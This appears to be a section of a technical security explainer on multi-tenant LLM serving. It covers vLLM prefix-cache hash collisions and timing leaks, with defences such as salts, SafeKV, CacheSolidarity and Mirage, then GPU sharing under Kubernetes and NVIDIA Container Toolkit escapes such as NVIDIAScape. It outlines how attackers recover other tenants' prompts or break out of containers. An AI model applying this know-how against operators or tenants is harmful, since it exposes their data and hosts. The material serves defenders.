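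vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, whose result for Python's empty value, None, became a predictable constant in Python 3.12. According to GitHub's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), someone who knew a prompt in use could construct another with the same hash and send it first. The server would then reuse the attacker's cached state when the victim's prompt arrived.

The flaw, CVE-2025-25183, could distort the victim's answer, but it did not let the attacker read the victim's prompt. OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) gives it a severity score of 2.6. The developers fixed it in version 0.7.2 by starting the hashes from a different, unpredictable value each time vLLM runs. Collisions could still happen by accident, but in GitHub's example, a cache of 50,000 messages would have about one per trillion requests.

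Since version 0.11, vLLM has by default used SHA-256, a hash function designed to make collisions impractical to find. Operators can switch to xxHash, which is faster but lacks this protection. According to the documentation, collisions could then leak private information between tenants.

### A fix that is off by default

vLLM's timing leak has its own identifier, CVE-2025-46570. In GitHub's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), the developers report that the time differences in their tests were large enough to exploit. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists versions before 0.9.0 as affected and again gives a score of 2.6. The score assumes only a minor loss of confidential data, which is hard to reconcile with the complete prompts that Wu and colleagues recovered from a similar cache.

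According to Pennas and colleagues, vLLM responded to this disclosure by adding an optional cache_salt setting, but it still shares the cache among all users by default. An updated server that doesn't use salts is therefore still vulnerable to timing attacks, even though a security scanner that relies on version numbers would report it as fixed.

A salt is an extra value that vLLM includes in the hash of a prompt's first block. Each block's hash depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes them all, and requests with different salts never match. An operator can give each tenant, such as a department, a secret salt that is hard to guess. People in that department then share a cache, and other departments cannot test guesses against it. Because the salt arrives as part of the request, a reverse proxy should set it and overwrite any value the client sends. Otherwise, a client could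 leave it out and share a cache with everyone else who did the same.

### What the defences cost

The vLLM documentation says salts protect users "without compromising performance". This is true if tenants' prompts have little in common. If the prompts often begin with the same long text, the server has to process and store that text once for each tenant.

Yan and Zhang measured this slowdown with public prompts from 500 simulated users. Separate caches and salts both raised the median time to first token by 44% to 46% on the 14B model at moderate load, and several-fold on the smallest model as the load rose. In a test with sensitive shared prompts and a saturated GPU, separation roughly tripled the median time. On Llama 3 8B, the server handled at most about 14 requests per second with separate caches and about 1.6 times as many with full sharing. Yan and Zhang's description suggests that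 each request had its own salt, which would also have prevented reuse within a tenant. If so, one salt per department should add less delay.

Other measurements vary widely. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that separate caches raised the time to first token by 2% to 9% for Llama 2 13B and by 8% to 39% for the 70B version. Pennas and colleagues found that separate caches made almost no difference when users had no text in common. An operator can therefore estimate the slowdown from separate caches by checking how much opening text different tenants' prompts share.

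Selective sharing tries to separate only sensitive text. Chu and colleagues' SafeKV treats each new cache block as private and checks it in the background. It first looks for patterns such as email addresses, then uses a small language model, and sends any uncertain cases to the main model. Other users can reuse a block only after it passes. In multi-turn chats, full separation raised the time to first token by 50% on a large Qwen model and by 118% on DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12% and 34% for SafeKV.

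SafeKV's weak point is recognising what is sensitive. On short prompts with obvious personal details, the small model was right about 97% of the time. On longer prompts, where a detail was sensitive only in context, its accuracy fell to roughly 50%, although using DeepSeek-R1 as the main model raised this above 90%. The main model receives only the cases that the small one marks as uncertain, so it cannot correct mistakes the small model makes with confidence. SafeKV also monitors for suspicious reuse, but Chu and colleagues describe the trigger inconsistently, as an unusually large number of users relative to the number of matches in one place and an unusually small number in another.

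Pennas and colleagues' system, CacheSolidarity, ignores the meaning of the text. When a second user reuses a cached beginning, the system marks where the match ended. From then on, other users can reuse the text up to that point but not the first user's continuation. In the clinic example, other users could share the template but could not test names. An attacker still gets a match if their first guess is correct or their target is in the first block.

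Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, keeps the shared cache but hides the time difference when someone appears to be guessing another user's prompt. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive beginning. The first goes through at normal speed, but if others follow quickly, Mirage delays the replies so that matches take as long as misses, and it shuffles replies that arrive together. In one test, a legitimate first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418. Because Mirage counts continuations separately for each account, an attacker with many accounts would presumably get one undelayed guess from each.

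| Defence | Increase in time to first token over full sharing | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each user | 2% to 118% in most tests, several-fold under heavy load | Attacks found up to 1.0% of targets (Yan and Zhang) |
| Salts | 44% to 46% on a 14B model, several-fold on a small model under heavy load | Attacks found none (Yan and Zhang) |
| SafeKV | 12% and 34% in multi-turn chats | About 3% of prompts (Pennas and colleagues) |
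| CacheSolidarity | 5% to 10% | About 4% of prompts (Pennas and colleagues) |
| Mirage | Up to 1.5% for public prompts | Attacks found up to 0.4% of targets (Yan and Zhang) |

The overheads come from different models and workloads, so small differences between rows mean little. The 1.0% for separate caches is about what guessing alone would produce. Pennas and colleagues had to build their own version of SafeKV because its code was not public.

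For an organisation with a few large departments, a separate secret salt for each department is probably the best choice. vLLM already supports this, and it does not depend on software detecting secrets or attackers. People in the same department can still test guesses against each other's prompts, so a team that handles especially sensitive records may need a salt for each user.

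## The NVIDIA device plugin: how Kubernetes pods share a GPU

When each tenant has a separate inference server, tenants' prompts don't share a heap or prefix cache, but several servers may still share a GPU. In a Kubernetes cluster, each server normally runs in its own pod, and NVIDIA's device plugin can share one GPU among several pods through time-slicing, MPS or MIG. Which of these the administrator chooses largely determines what one tenant's pod can do to another's.

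### From request to GPU

Every machine in a cluster runs an agent called the kubelet, which starts the machine's containers. The kubelet has no built-in knowledge of GPUs and relies on device plugins for it. Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* and a technical blog article, ssup2's *Kubernetes NVIDIA Device Plugin*, describe how the two work together:

1. The plugin opens a Unix socket in a fixed directory on the machine, /var/lib/kubelet/device-plugins.
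2. It registers with the kubelet through another socket in that directory. The registration message gives the name of the plugin's socket, the protocol version and the type of device, such as nvidia.com/gpu.
3. The kubelet requests a list of devices. The plugin returns the ID and health of each GPU and sends a new list whenever something changes.
4. The kubelet reports the number of GPUs to the cluster's central server. The Kubernetes scheduler uses this number to find a machine for each pod that requests a GPU.
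5. When the pod reaches the machine, the kubelet sends the plugin an allocation request with the IDs of the chosen devices.
6. The plugin replies with a list of changes to the container's configuration. The kubelet passes them to the container runtime, the program that creates the container.

The plugin's reply can include environment variables, device files (which programs use to access hardware) and host directories to mount inside the container. According to ssup2, NVIDIA's plugin sets the NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES environment variable to the ID of the allocated GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a separate package, then adds that GPU to the container. Flaws in the toolkit have allowed container escapes.

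The original design, Kubernetes' *KEP-3573*, mentions that a plugin could clean GPU memory before a container starts. Kubernetes does not require this, so the protocol alone does not guarantee that a pod receives a GPU free of the previous pod's data.

### What the plugin's privileges allow

Only privileged programs can access the socket directory, so the plugin has to run as a privileged container, which has almost as much power over the machine as an administrator. Anyone who takes over the plugin can therefore reach every pod on that machine, including pods that do not use a GPU.

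Write access to the socket directory is nearly as dangerous. The registration message contains no password or key, so the kubelet relies on file permissions to block false plugins. An attacker who can write to the directory could register a false plugin, or replace NVIDIA's, and then answer allocation requests. Those answers can add host directories and devices to a container, so the attacker could give their own container access to the host's files. They could also put two tenants on the same GPU or deny GPUs to everyone. These risks are inferred from the protocol, not from a real attack.

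The kubelet also has a socket for monitoring programs, in a different directory. It lists each running pod's name, its namespace and the IDs of its GPUs. (A namespace is a named section of a cluster, and many organisations give each team its own.) An attacker who could use this socket would learn which tenants share a GPU.

Ordinary pods have no need for either directory. Operators can protect both by forbidding tenants to run privileged containers or mount host directories.

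### Reporting one GPU as several

Kubernetes allocates devices in whole numbers and does not let containers share one. NVIDIA's plugin works around this by reporting more GPUs than the machine has. In an example in NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, the administrator sets four replicas, so a machine with one GPU advertises four. The scheduler can then assign one of these to each of four pods, which take turns on the same physical GPU.

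By default, the plugin advertises these replicas under the same name as whole GPUs. A tenant whose pod had a GPU to itself may therefore start sharing one after an administrator changes the plugin's settings, even if the tenant changes nothing. The tenant can see this in the machine's details in Kubernetes, where the GPU count has gone up, one label gives the number of replicas, and another gives a product name ending in "SHARED".

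The administrator can have the plugin call shared GPUs nvidia.com/gpu.shared instead, so that pods get one only if they ask for it. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends the default name because existing configurations keep working, but the separate name for clusters with both shared and dedicated GPUs. The separate name is safer when some tenants expect a GPU to themselves.

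After an administrator turns sharing off, two tenants can go on sharing a GPU until one of their pods ends. The plugin applies new settings only after the administrator restarts it, and pods that are already running stay where they are.

### What "no memory isolation" means

NVIDIA writes that replicas have no memory or fault isolation. Kubernetes' *Time-slicing*, a guide to a newer driver, adds that all containers sharing a GPU "access the same GPU memory". These statements do not by themselves establish that one pod can read another's prompts.

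Time-slicing does not allow that by itself. Each process still has its own CUDA context, whose addresses do not lead to another pod's data, and the GPU switches from one context to the next, as NVIDIA's *Architecture* explains. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* makes the distinction clearly: time-sharing separates address spaces in software but enforces no limit on memory use. The pods draw on one pool of memory, and any of them can use it up. (Data left behind by earlier programs and hardware side channels are separate problems, which address spaces do not solve.)

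Google Cloud lists error isolation among the features of time-sharing, while NVIDIA writes that it provides none. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, provide evidence for Google Cloud's version. They traced NVIDIA's driver and found that after a fatal fault, such as an attempt to use an address that does not exist, it shuts down all the work in the scheduling group where the fault occurred. Under time-slicing each process has its own group, so other processes should continue.

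Part of their testing supports this. They triggered five kinds of fatal fault in the GPU's computing units while a standby process waited in its own context on the same GPU, and the standby survived all five. But a failure of the GPU itself, for example from overheating, requires a full reset and stops every pod.

NVIDIA's statement is therefore best read as a refusal to guarantee anything. In practice, a time-sliced pod is more likely to bring down the other pods on its GPU by using up GPU memory than by crashing.

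### Four servers on one 40 GB GPU

Suppose an administrator offers a 40 GB GPU as four replicas and four departments each start an inference server on it. The first server reserves 90% of the GPU's memory for its weights and KV cache:

0.9 × 40 GB = 36 GB, which leaves 4 GB for the other three

Even an idle CUDA program takes up some memory. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a standby process needed about 600 MiB for its context and other private data. At that rate, the three remaining servers would use about 1.9 GB before loading anything, leaving 2.1 GB. If they split that equally, each would have 0.7 GB, too little to load even a model with half a billion weights, which takes 1 GB at 16 bits.

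Kubernetes would still accept the placement because it counts replicas, not gigabytes. The three servers would fail with out-of-memory errors, and Kubernetes would normally keep restarting them. If the first server then restarted too, another might take some of the memory before the first could reserve its 36 GB again, so the result depends on which server starts first.

The first department has done nothing malicious; its server behaves as it would on a dedicated GPU. The administrator could fix the problem by having all four servers reserve less memory, but this works only if every department cooperates, because the GPU does not enforce those limits. AWS suggests basing the number of replicas on how much memory the pods need.

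The administrator may also struggle to find which pod filled the GPU. DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring tool for data centres, would show that the GPU was full, but it cannot attribute GPU use to individual containers under time-slicing.

A pod can also easily take more than its share of processing time. NVIDIA explains that the GPU gives each process an equal share of time and that a pod can start as many processes as it likes. If one pod runs five busy processes and the other three run one each, the first gets 5/8 of the time. Requesting two replicas does not double a pod's share, and administrators can set the plugin to reject requests for more than one.

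### MPS: limits on memory and compute

Unlike time-slicing, MPS can limit how much of the GPU each process uses. Lezar (2024), in *MPS Support in the Kubernetes GPU Device Plugin*, gives the plugin's formulas:

memory limit = total memory ÷ replicas

compute limit = 100% ÷ replicas

With four replicas on the 40 GB GPU, each is limited to 10 GB of memory and 25% of the compute. The first server's attempt to reserve 36 GB would fail, and the other three would keep their shares. But no server could load Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, because the model's weights alone take 16 GB.

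NVIDIA describes these limits as applying to each MPS client, which is a process and not a pod, so a pod that starts several processes could apparently take more than one share. The compute limit caps a client's use but does not reserve capacity for it, and work from different pods can run on the same computing unit at the same time.

A program might also try to avoid the limits by bypassing MPS. The plugin prevents this by putting the GPU in a mode that accepts only one process directly, and the MPS server is that process.

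Pods using MPS cannot normally read each other's memory on current GPUs, because each client has had its own address space since the Volta generation of 2017. Liu and colleagues also treat memory corruption as confined to the faulty client's own data, although they describe the clients as sharing one CUDA context. On older GPUs, clients shared an address space, so, according to NVIDIA, a program that wrote past the end of its memory could change another program's data without causing an error.

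An MPS server also normally accepts programs from only one Linux user at a time and makes other users wait. This safeguard does little in Kubernetes because containers that belong to different tenants often run under the same user ID, frequently root, so MPS would treat them as one user. A multi-user mode removes the restriction and connects everyone as root, with shared log files. NVIDIA advises administrators to confirm they can do without isolation between users before enabling it.

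### One pod's fault stops the others

MPS handles faults much worse than time-slicing. It puts the clients' computing work in one scheduling group, so when the driver shuts down the group after a fault, every client fails.

Liu and colleagues examined 19 kinds of fault and found that a program could trigger 14 of them. When they triggered each of the 14 next to a healthy process, 12 also killed the healthy process. The two exceptions involved the part of the GPU that copies data, where each client has its own group. The most common faults are among those that spread. In a study of 2.1 million hours of H100 use that Liu and colleagues cite, 94% of reported faults were memory faults.

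A tenant who can run their own GPU programs could cause such a fault deliberately by using an invalid address. An ordinary user of an inference server cannot do this directly, but a request that triggers a bug in the server might have the same effect. Every other server on the GPU then has to restart. In Liu and colleagues' tests, restarting a server with a 14-billion-weight model took 19 seconds, and an attacker could repeat the fault as soon as the servers were back.

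A fault can also spread to other GPUs. In NVIDIA's example, client A uses GPU 0, client B uses GPUs 0 and 1, and client C uses only GPU 1. If A causes a fatal fault, B has to exit because it shares GPU 0 with A, and C has to exit because it shares GPU 1 with B. An inference server that divides a model between two GPUs would be in B's position. The MPS server accepts no new clients on the affected GPUs until all the old ones have exited, so one pod that fails to exit can delay recovery for every pod that uses those GPUs.

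NVIDIA warns that if an MPS client ends abruptly while the GPU is still working for it, other clients may hang, fail or suffer data corruption. Kubernetes can cause this when it stops a pod, which it does routinely, for example during updates. MPS has a command that ends a client's work safely, but an administrator has to arrange for Kubernetes to run it before stopping a pod.

NVIDIA has recently reduced the problem. Its *Common Tasks* explains that from driver version r610, administrators can divide the computing units into fixed partitions, which keeps certain faults within one partition. Each unit then belongs to a single partition, so the driver can identify where a fault came from. NVIDIA calls the isolation partial and does not specify whether it covers memory faults. Clients also can no longer borrow idle units from other partitions.

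Liu and colleagues kept the units shared. They changed about 1,000 lines of NVIDIA's open-source driver code so that an invalid memory access goes to a harmless dummy page while the driver stops the faulty process. This contained all seven memory faults that had spread. The other five faults arise in the computing units and are handled by firmware that NVIDIA does not publish, so the researchers kept standby processes ready for them. This reduced the interruption to 355 milliseconds in one test. Operators would have to run a modified driver to get the same protection against memory faults.

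### Stricter memory limits in MPS v3

MPS v3, a newer version of the service, can limit GPU memory for each container instead of each process. It does this through cgroups, the Linux feature that already limits containers' use of main memory. It needs CUDA 13.4 or later, according to NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning*.

Each container has a soft and a hard limit on GPU memory. Memory up to the soft limit is guaranteed. A container can use more, up to the hard limit, but other containers may need that memory. Requests for memory beyond the hard limit fail. If a container runs out of memory while still within its soft limit, MPS can make room by terminating a process in another container that has exceeded its own. On the 40 GB GPU, soft limits of 10 GB would let one server use more than 10 GB while the others were idle, but MPS could terminate its process when they became busy.

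A GPU could be less protected than its administrator expects, for two reasons. First, managed memory, which moves automatically between the GPU and main memory, counts towards the limit only while it is in main memory. Second, a limit set on a pod's group may not apply to the container inside it, because the container can have its own group with no limit. NVIDIA therefore recommends finding the container's group and setting the limit there.

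### MIG: separate hardware

MIG divides a supported GPU into up to seven instances. NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* explains that each instance has its own path through the memory system, including separate memory controllers and a separate part of the L2 cache. A pod in one instance cannot use up another instance's memory or slow its memory access, and a fault in one instance does not affect the others.

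This protection makes MIG less flexible. Instances come in a few fixed sizes, and administrators have to stop the pods before changing the instances' sizes. On a 40 GB A100, the 2g.10gb size combines 10 GB of memory with two of the seven compute slices. Four instances would need eight slices, so only three fit, and the fourth department in the example would need another arrangement. MIG is also unavailable on many GPUs. AWS says its g5, g6 and g6e machines don't support it.

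Dividing a MIG instance further can undo some of the separation between pods. As ssup2 explains, a GPU instance has its own memory but can contain several compute instances that share it. NVIDIA's device plugin can also time-slice a MIG instance among several pods. In either case, pods sharing the instance can exhaust each other's memory, although they remain separate from the rest of the GPU. Tenants who need MIG's full protection should each have a whole GPU instance.

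| | Time-slicing | MPS on current GPUs | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address space | Separate for each process | Separate for each process | Separate, with separate hardware paths to memory |
| Memory limit | None | For each process, or for each container in MPS v3 | Fixed size for each instance |
| Fatal fault in one program | Other pods normally continue | Usually stops every pod on the GPU | Affects only its own instance |
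| Compute | Equal turns for each process | Simultaneous, with a ceiling but no reservation | Own computing units for each instance |

MIG is clearly the best of the three for tenants who do not trust each other. Of the other two, MPS better protects a server from a neighbour that takes too much memory, and time-slicing better protects it from one that crashes, so the choice depends on which problem is more likely.

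### GPUs that a pod never requested

All of this assumes that a pod uses only the GPU it received from the plugin. A container can sometimes get other GPUs through NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES, the environment variable that sets which GPUs NVIDIA's software adds to a container.

The variable can contain a list of GPUs, "none" or "all". According to NVIDIA's *Specialized Configurations with Docker*, the company's base CUDA images set it to "all". When a pod requests a GPU, the plugin is supposed to replace this value with the allocated GPU's ID. If a pod doesn't request a GPU, Kubernetes never calls the plugin, and the image's value remains. NVIDIA's software may then give the container every GPU on the machine, because it does not check whether Kubernetes allocated them.

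Anyscale, a company that sells a platform for running AI programs, describes a pod that requested one GPU and could see all eight. It lists three common causes: an image that overrides the variable, a pod that does not request a GPU, and a misconfigured plugin or container runtime. A tenant could also set the variable deliberately.

Kubernetes does not count the extra GPUs, so its scheduler may treat them as free and assign them to other pods. A tenant who paid for a dedicated GPU could then be sharing it with another tenant. The other tenant still could not read the first tenant's memory through ordinary addresses, but could exhaust the GPU's memory or look for side channels.

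Two settings of NVIDIA's container runtime prevent this. Bottlerocket's *nvidia-container-runtime* describes them for Bottlerocket, Amazon's operating system for running containers, which uses the safe values by default:

- The runtime ignores the variable in unprivileged containers.
- It reads the list of GPUs from mounts in the container's configuration instead.

An image can set an environment variable but cannot add a mount from the host. A user who can mount host files might still add an entry to the list, which is another reason to forbid such mounts. The settings also do not restrict privileged containers, which can generally use the host's devices anyway.

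Since version 1.31, Kubernetes has fully supported another method, in which the plugin names the allocated GPUs in a standard format called CDI. The plugin then doesn't need to pass them through an environment variable, but an administrator still has to make sure the runtime ignores that variable. An administrator can test this by starting an unprivileged pod from a CUDA base image without requesting a GPU. The cluster is exposed if a GPU is visible inside the pod.

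### Dynamic Resource Allocation

With a device plugin, a pod can request a number of GPUs but cannot control who else uses them. Lezar notes that device plugins "do not provide controlled sharing". Pods from any namespace may receive replicas of the same GPU, unless the administrator keeps tenants on separate machines.

Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) is a newer way for Kubernetes to assign devices. A pod refers to a resource claim, an object that describes the device the pod needs and how to share it. NVIDIA's DRA driver replaces the device plugin on a machine because the two cannot run side by side.

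Pods can share a GPU by referring to the same claim. A claim belongs to one namespace, so if each tenant has its own namespace, this method cannot put two tenants on the same GPU. That is an improvement over the plugin. Kubernetes creates a separate claim for each pod from a template, so a common template would let only containers within the same pod share a GPU, although AWS writes that pods can share this way too.

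DRA changes who can share a GPU, but it does not strengthen the separation between pods sharing one. Time-sliced pods still have no memory limit. With MPS, the driver starts a separate control program for each claim and can limit each client's memory and compute, according to Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*. For example, an administrator could allow each client half of the compute capacity and 10 GiB of memory. A fatal fault caused by one client's program can still affect the others.

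Both sharing methods are alpha (early-stage) features and are off by default. The same is true of consumable shares, an option that restores sharing between tenants by dividing each GPU into shares that pods in different namespaces can claim. The shares determine only how many pods the scheduler places on a GPU, and AWS warns that they do not limit what a container uses once it is running. The driver also rejects MPS claims while this option is on, so tenants who share a GPU this way cannot have the driver's MPS memory limits either.

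## Escaping a GPU container through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Kubernetes decides which GPU a pod may use, but programs in the container also need driver files that match the driver on the host. An image's author cannot know which driver version the host will have, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds these files as the container starts.

The toolkit runs on the host as root, the Linux administrator account, and handles files and settings from the container image. An attacker who can exploit the toolkit through a malicious image can break out of the container and take control of the machine. The attacker can then reach every other tenant's inference server on that machine, regardless of how Kubernetes assigned the GPUs.

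### How a GPU container starts

The security company Wiz, which found two of the toolkit's most serious flaws, describes the steps for Docker:

1. Docker passes the container's definition to NVIDIA's runtime, which the toolkit makes the default when an administrator installs it.
2. NVIDIA's runtime adds a hook to the definition, which is an instruction to run an extra program at a certain point during start-up. It then calls runc, the standard program for creating containers.
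3. runc begins to build the container and runs the hook.
4. The hook mounts the GPU's device files and NVIDIA's libraries and tools, which makes them appear among the container's own files.
5. runc applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the container's program.

The hook runs after the image's files are in place but before many of the container's restrictions take effect. Once the container is set up, a program inside it can normally open only the container's own files, so a misleading file name or link does little harm. But the hook can open any file on the host, so it has to make sure that every path it takes from the image stays inside the container.

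### CVE-2024-0132: a path that changed after the check

In September 2024, Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's feature for running images built with a newer version of CUDA than the host's driver supports. Such images can include their own compatibility libraries, which the toolkit mounted where the container's programs would find them.

The toolkit worked out where all the library paths led and confined them to the container, then mounted the libraries one by one. Mounting one library could change where the next path led, but the toolkit did not check again. A malicious image could use this to make the toolkit mount the host's entire file system inside the container. llama-server's sleep mode has the same kind of error.

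The container could only read the host's files. But this restriction did not cover Unix sockets, and anyone who can send commands to Docker's socket can start a privileged container. Wiz used the socket to take full control of the host.

NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2 on 26 September 2024. According to an update from Wiz (2024), AWS confirmed that the flaw affected its managed Kubernetes service and Bottlerocket, and patched both. But NVIDIA's fix was incomplete. Wiz reports that NVIDIA's security team found an image could bypass it, and Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports the same problem.

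The bypass is CVE-2025-23359. Yupeng (2025) traces it to the same compatibility feature and lists versions up to 1.17.3 as affected. NVIDIA disclosed it in February 2025, so an operator who installed the September 2024 fix immediately could have wrongly believed for more than four months that the problem was solved. In version 1.17.4, the toolkit stopped mounting an image's compatibility libraries in the default library location unless the operator enabled this, according to GCVE's (2025) copy of NVIDIA's record.

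### NVIDIAScape: an image setting that reached a root program

Some images still needed those libraries, and the toolkit had another hook, enable-cuda-compat, to make them available. This hook contained CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz named NVIDIAScape. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the flaw affects every version up to 1.17.7 in CDI mode, but only versions from 1.17.5 onwards in the toolkit's older mode. This suggests that NVIDIA extended the hook to the older mode to replace the feature it had turned off for security in 1.17.4, and so introduced a new flaw in that mode.

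An image can set environment variables for the container's own program, but the hook also received them. The standard for container runtimes defines several types of hook. Some start with a clean environment, but the type NVIDIA chose inherits the image's variables unless the developer prevents it.

Certain environment variables change how Linux starts a program, including what code it loads. A container image could include a code library and set a variable that made the toolkit's hook load it. The hook ran as root on the host, so the image's code did too. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a failure to restrict environment variables before the hook starts.

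The attack was much easier than exploiting llama-server's memory errors. It did not depend on timing or memory addresses, and the image needed only the library and three lines of build instructions. Wiz confirmed the escape by writing a file on the host.

Wiz demonstrated the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July and gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.0. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it. Operators who could not update could turn the hook off, but images that relied on the compatibility libraries might then stop working.

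Many Kubernetes administrators install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which has its own version numbers. Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable, but NVIDIA's CVE record, which GCVE reproduces, lists only versions up to 25.3.0. Wiz's own instructions for installing the corrected toolkit separately apply only to versions before 25.3.1, which fits NVIDIA's limit better. Administrators can resolve the discrepancy by checking the toolkit's version directly.

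CDI, the standard format for naming a container's GPUs, avoided CVE-2024-0132 and its bypass because it did not use the affected code, but it did not protect against NVIDIAScape. Operators who switched to CDI to avoid those earlier flaws were vulnerable to NVIDIAScape in more versions of the toolkit than operators who had not switched.

### Managed AI services

Wiz considers the flaw most dangerous for managed AI services, where customers run their own images on shared GPU machines. In its article on NVIDIAScape, Wiz demonstrates the escape on a test machine, not against a provider, so its warning that the flaw could affect thousands of organisations is an estimate.

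In other research, Wiz found several cloud providers where CVE-2024-0132 was exploitable, and in some cases an attacker could have taken over an entire multi-tenant Kubernetes cluster. Wiz also reports that similar container escapes had earlier given it access to sensitive customer data at the model-hosting service Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean. These cases make the warning credible, since a provider that relied on containers alone would have had no other defense against NVIDIAScape.

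An organisation that hosts its own models faces the same risk if tenants can choose the images their pods run. Firewalls and API keys do not help, because the attack is inside the image. A user who can only send prompts cannot exploit these flaws, since the hook finishes before the inference server starts. The more likely attackers are a tenant who can deploy pods and the author of a public image that an employee downloads. Allowing only images from the organisation's own registry would reduce both risks, provided someone checks the images added to it.

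### What an escape gives the attacker

Root access to a GPU machine exposes far more than a flaw in one inference server. Bleeding Llama, for example, leaked parts of a single Ollama process's memory. After an escape, Wiz could debug any process on the host and monitor its network traffic. An attacker in that position can obtain:

- **Prompts and answers**, from the main memory of every inference server on the machine, and from logs and saved slots.
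- **Model weights**, from the files that the servers load. These may include models an organisation has trained on its own confidential data.
- **Credentials**, from environment variables, mounted files and the host's own configuration.

An attacker can use the credentials to reach systems beyond the machine. In its first article on CVE-2024-0132, Wiz warns that an escape in Kubernetes may expose the data and secrets of other applications on the same machine or across the cluster. At a cloud provider, the host's secrets might give the attacker access to the systems that control the service for all customers.

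Dividing the GPU, even with MIG, does not prevent any of this because tenants' servers still share a host and its kernel. The toolkit's flaws are in how it handles files and settings on that host, and an attacker with root access can read a prompt in main memory before it reaches the GPU.

### Flaws in the GPU driver

An attacker inside a container can also attack the host through the GPU driver. The device files that the toolkit mounts let programs in the container send commands to the driver, which runs in the host's kernel. Quarkslab, a security company, found two bugs that an unprivileged process could trigger in the open-source version of NVIDIA's Linux driver. Its demonstration could read and write kernel memory, which is usually enough to take over a machine.

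eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes a later driver flaw, CVE-2025-33219 (severity score 7.8). It is an integer overflow in the Linux driver that could let an attacker run code with higher privileges. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed five more high-severity driver flaws for Linux and Windows.

Driver flaws are exposed to more attackers than toolkit flaws, because any program already running in a GPU container may be able to exploit them. For example, an outsider who takes over an inference server through unsafe pickle deserialization could then try to reach the host without supplying a container image.

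Attackers appear to have used such a flaw in late 2026 against NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), the company logged the first attempt on 29 November and announced on 6 December that attackers had exploited NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities to breach containers in its Gwangju region and had installed malware. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that malicious code was later found on some hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines, and that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses.

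NHN Cloud has not named the flaws or confirmed any theft of personal data. It is also unclear how the attackers got from the containers to the hypervisors. The company disabled part of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges that it believed had leaked, so the attackers may have used stolen credentials. Even so, the case is the best evidence that attackers use GPU containers to get into a provider's other systems.

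### The toolkit's flaws up to 2026

NVIDIA has continued to find and fix flaws in the toolkit. Wiz's *CVE-2024-0135* describes one from January 2025 that let a crafted image modify a program on the host. Another, CVE-2026-24260, again arises because the toolkit checks something and then uses it after it may have changed. NVIDIA disclosed and patched it on 1 July 2026, with a severity score of 8.5, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260*.

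| Flaw | Disclosed | What went wrong | Toolkit versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | A path could change between check and use | Up to 1.16.1 |
| CVE-2024-0135 | January 2025 | An image could modify a program on the host | Up to 1.17.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | The fix for CVE-2024-0132 was incomplete | Up to 1.17.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | A root program accepted the image's environment variables | Up to 1.17.7 |
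| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Something could change between check and use | Up to 1.19.0 |

Operators therefore need at least version 1.19.1, which Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* confirms as fixed. Red Hat already ships that version, so OffSeq, which lists no fixed version, is wrong to suggest waiting for one. Red Hat knows of no workaround it considers practical. OffSeq had found no reports of exploitation by 13 November 2026.

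NVIDIA's short description, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), does not identify the file or setting involved. huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit*, a page on a site that pays researchers for reporting flaws, lists several reports of container escapes filed between March and May 2026. One describes a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in a CDI hook, and the site marked it as a duplicate of an earlier report. It may concern CVE-2026-24260, but nothing on the page confirms this. Other reports were still pending, so the flaws they describe are unconfirmed.

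### Sandboxed runtimes and virtual machines

After each discovery, Wiz advised against relying on containers alone to separate tenants and recommended adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation.

A sandboxed runtime is the smaller change. Google's gVisor sits between the container and the host's kernel and handles most of the container's requests itself, so a kernel flaw is harder to reach. Wiz confirmed that a malicious image could still exploit CVE-2024-0132 to have host files mounted inside the sandbox, because the toolkit did the mounting from outside. The final step, taking over the host through Docker's socket, needed changes on some Linux distributions. gVisor also has to pass GPU commands to NVIDIA's driver, so it can limit access to driver flaws but not remove it. It adds useful protection for GPU containers but is too weak to rely on for separating tenants who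 do not trust each other.

If the toolkit runs inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, an image that escapes its container gains root access to the virtual machine, not the host. If the virtual machine also has a whole GPU to itself, the driver runs inside it too, so most driver flaws also expose only the virtual machine.

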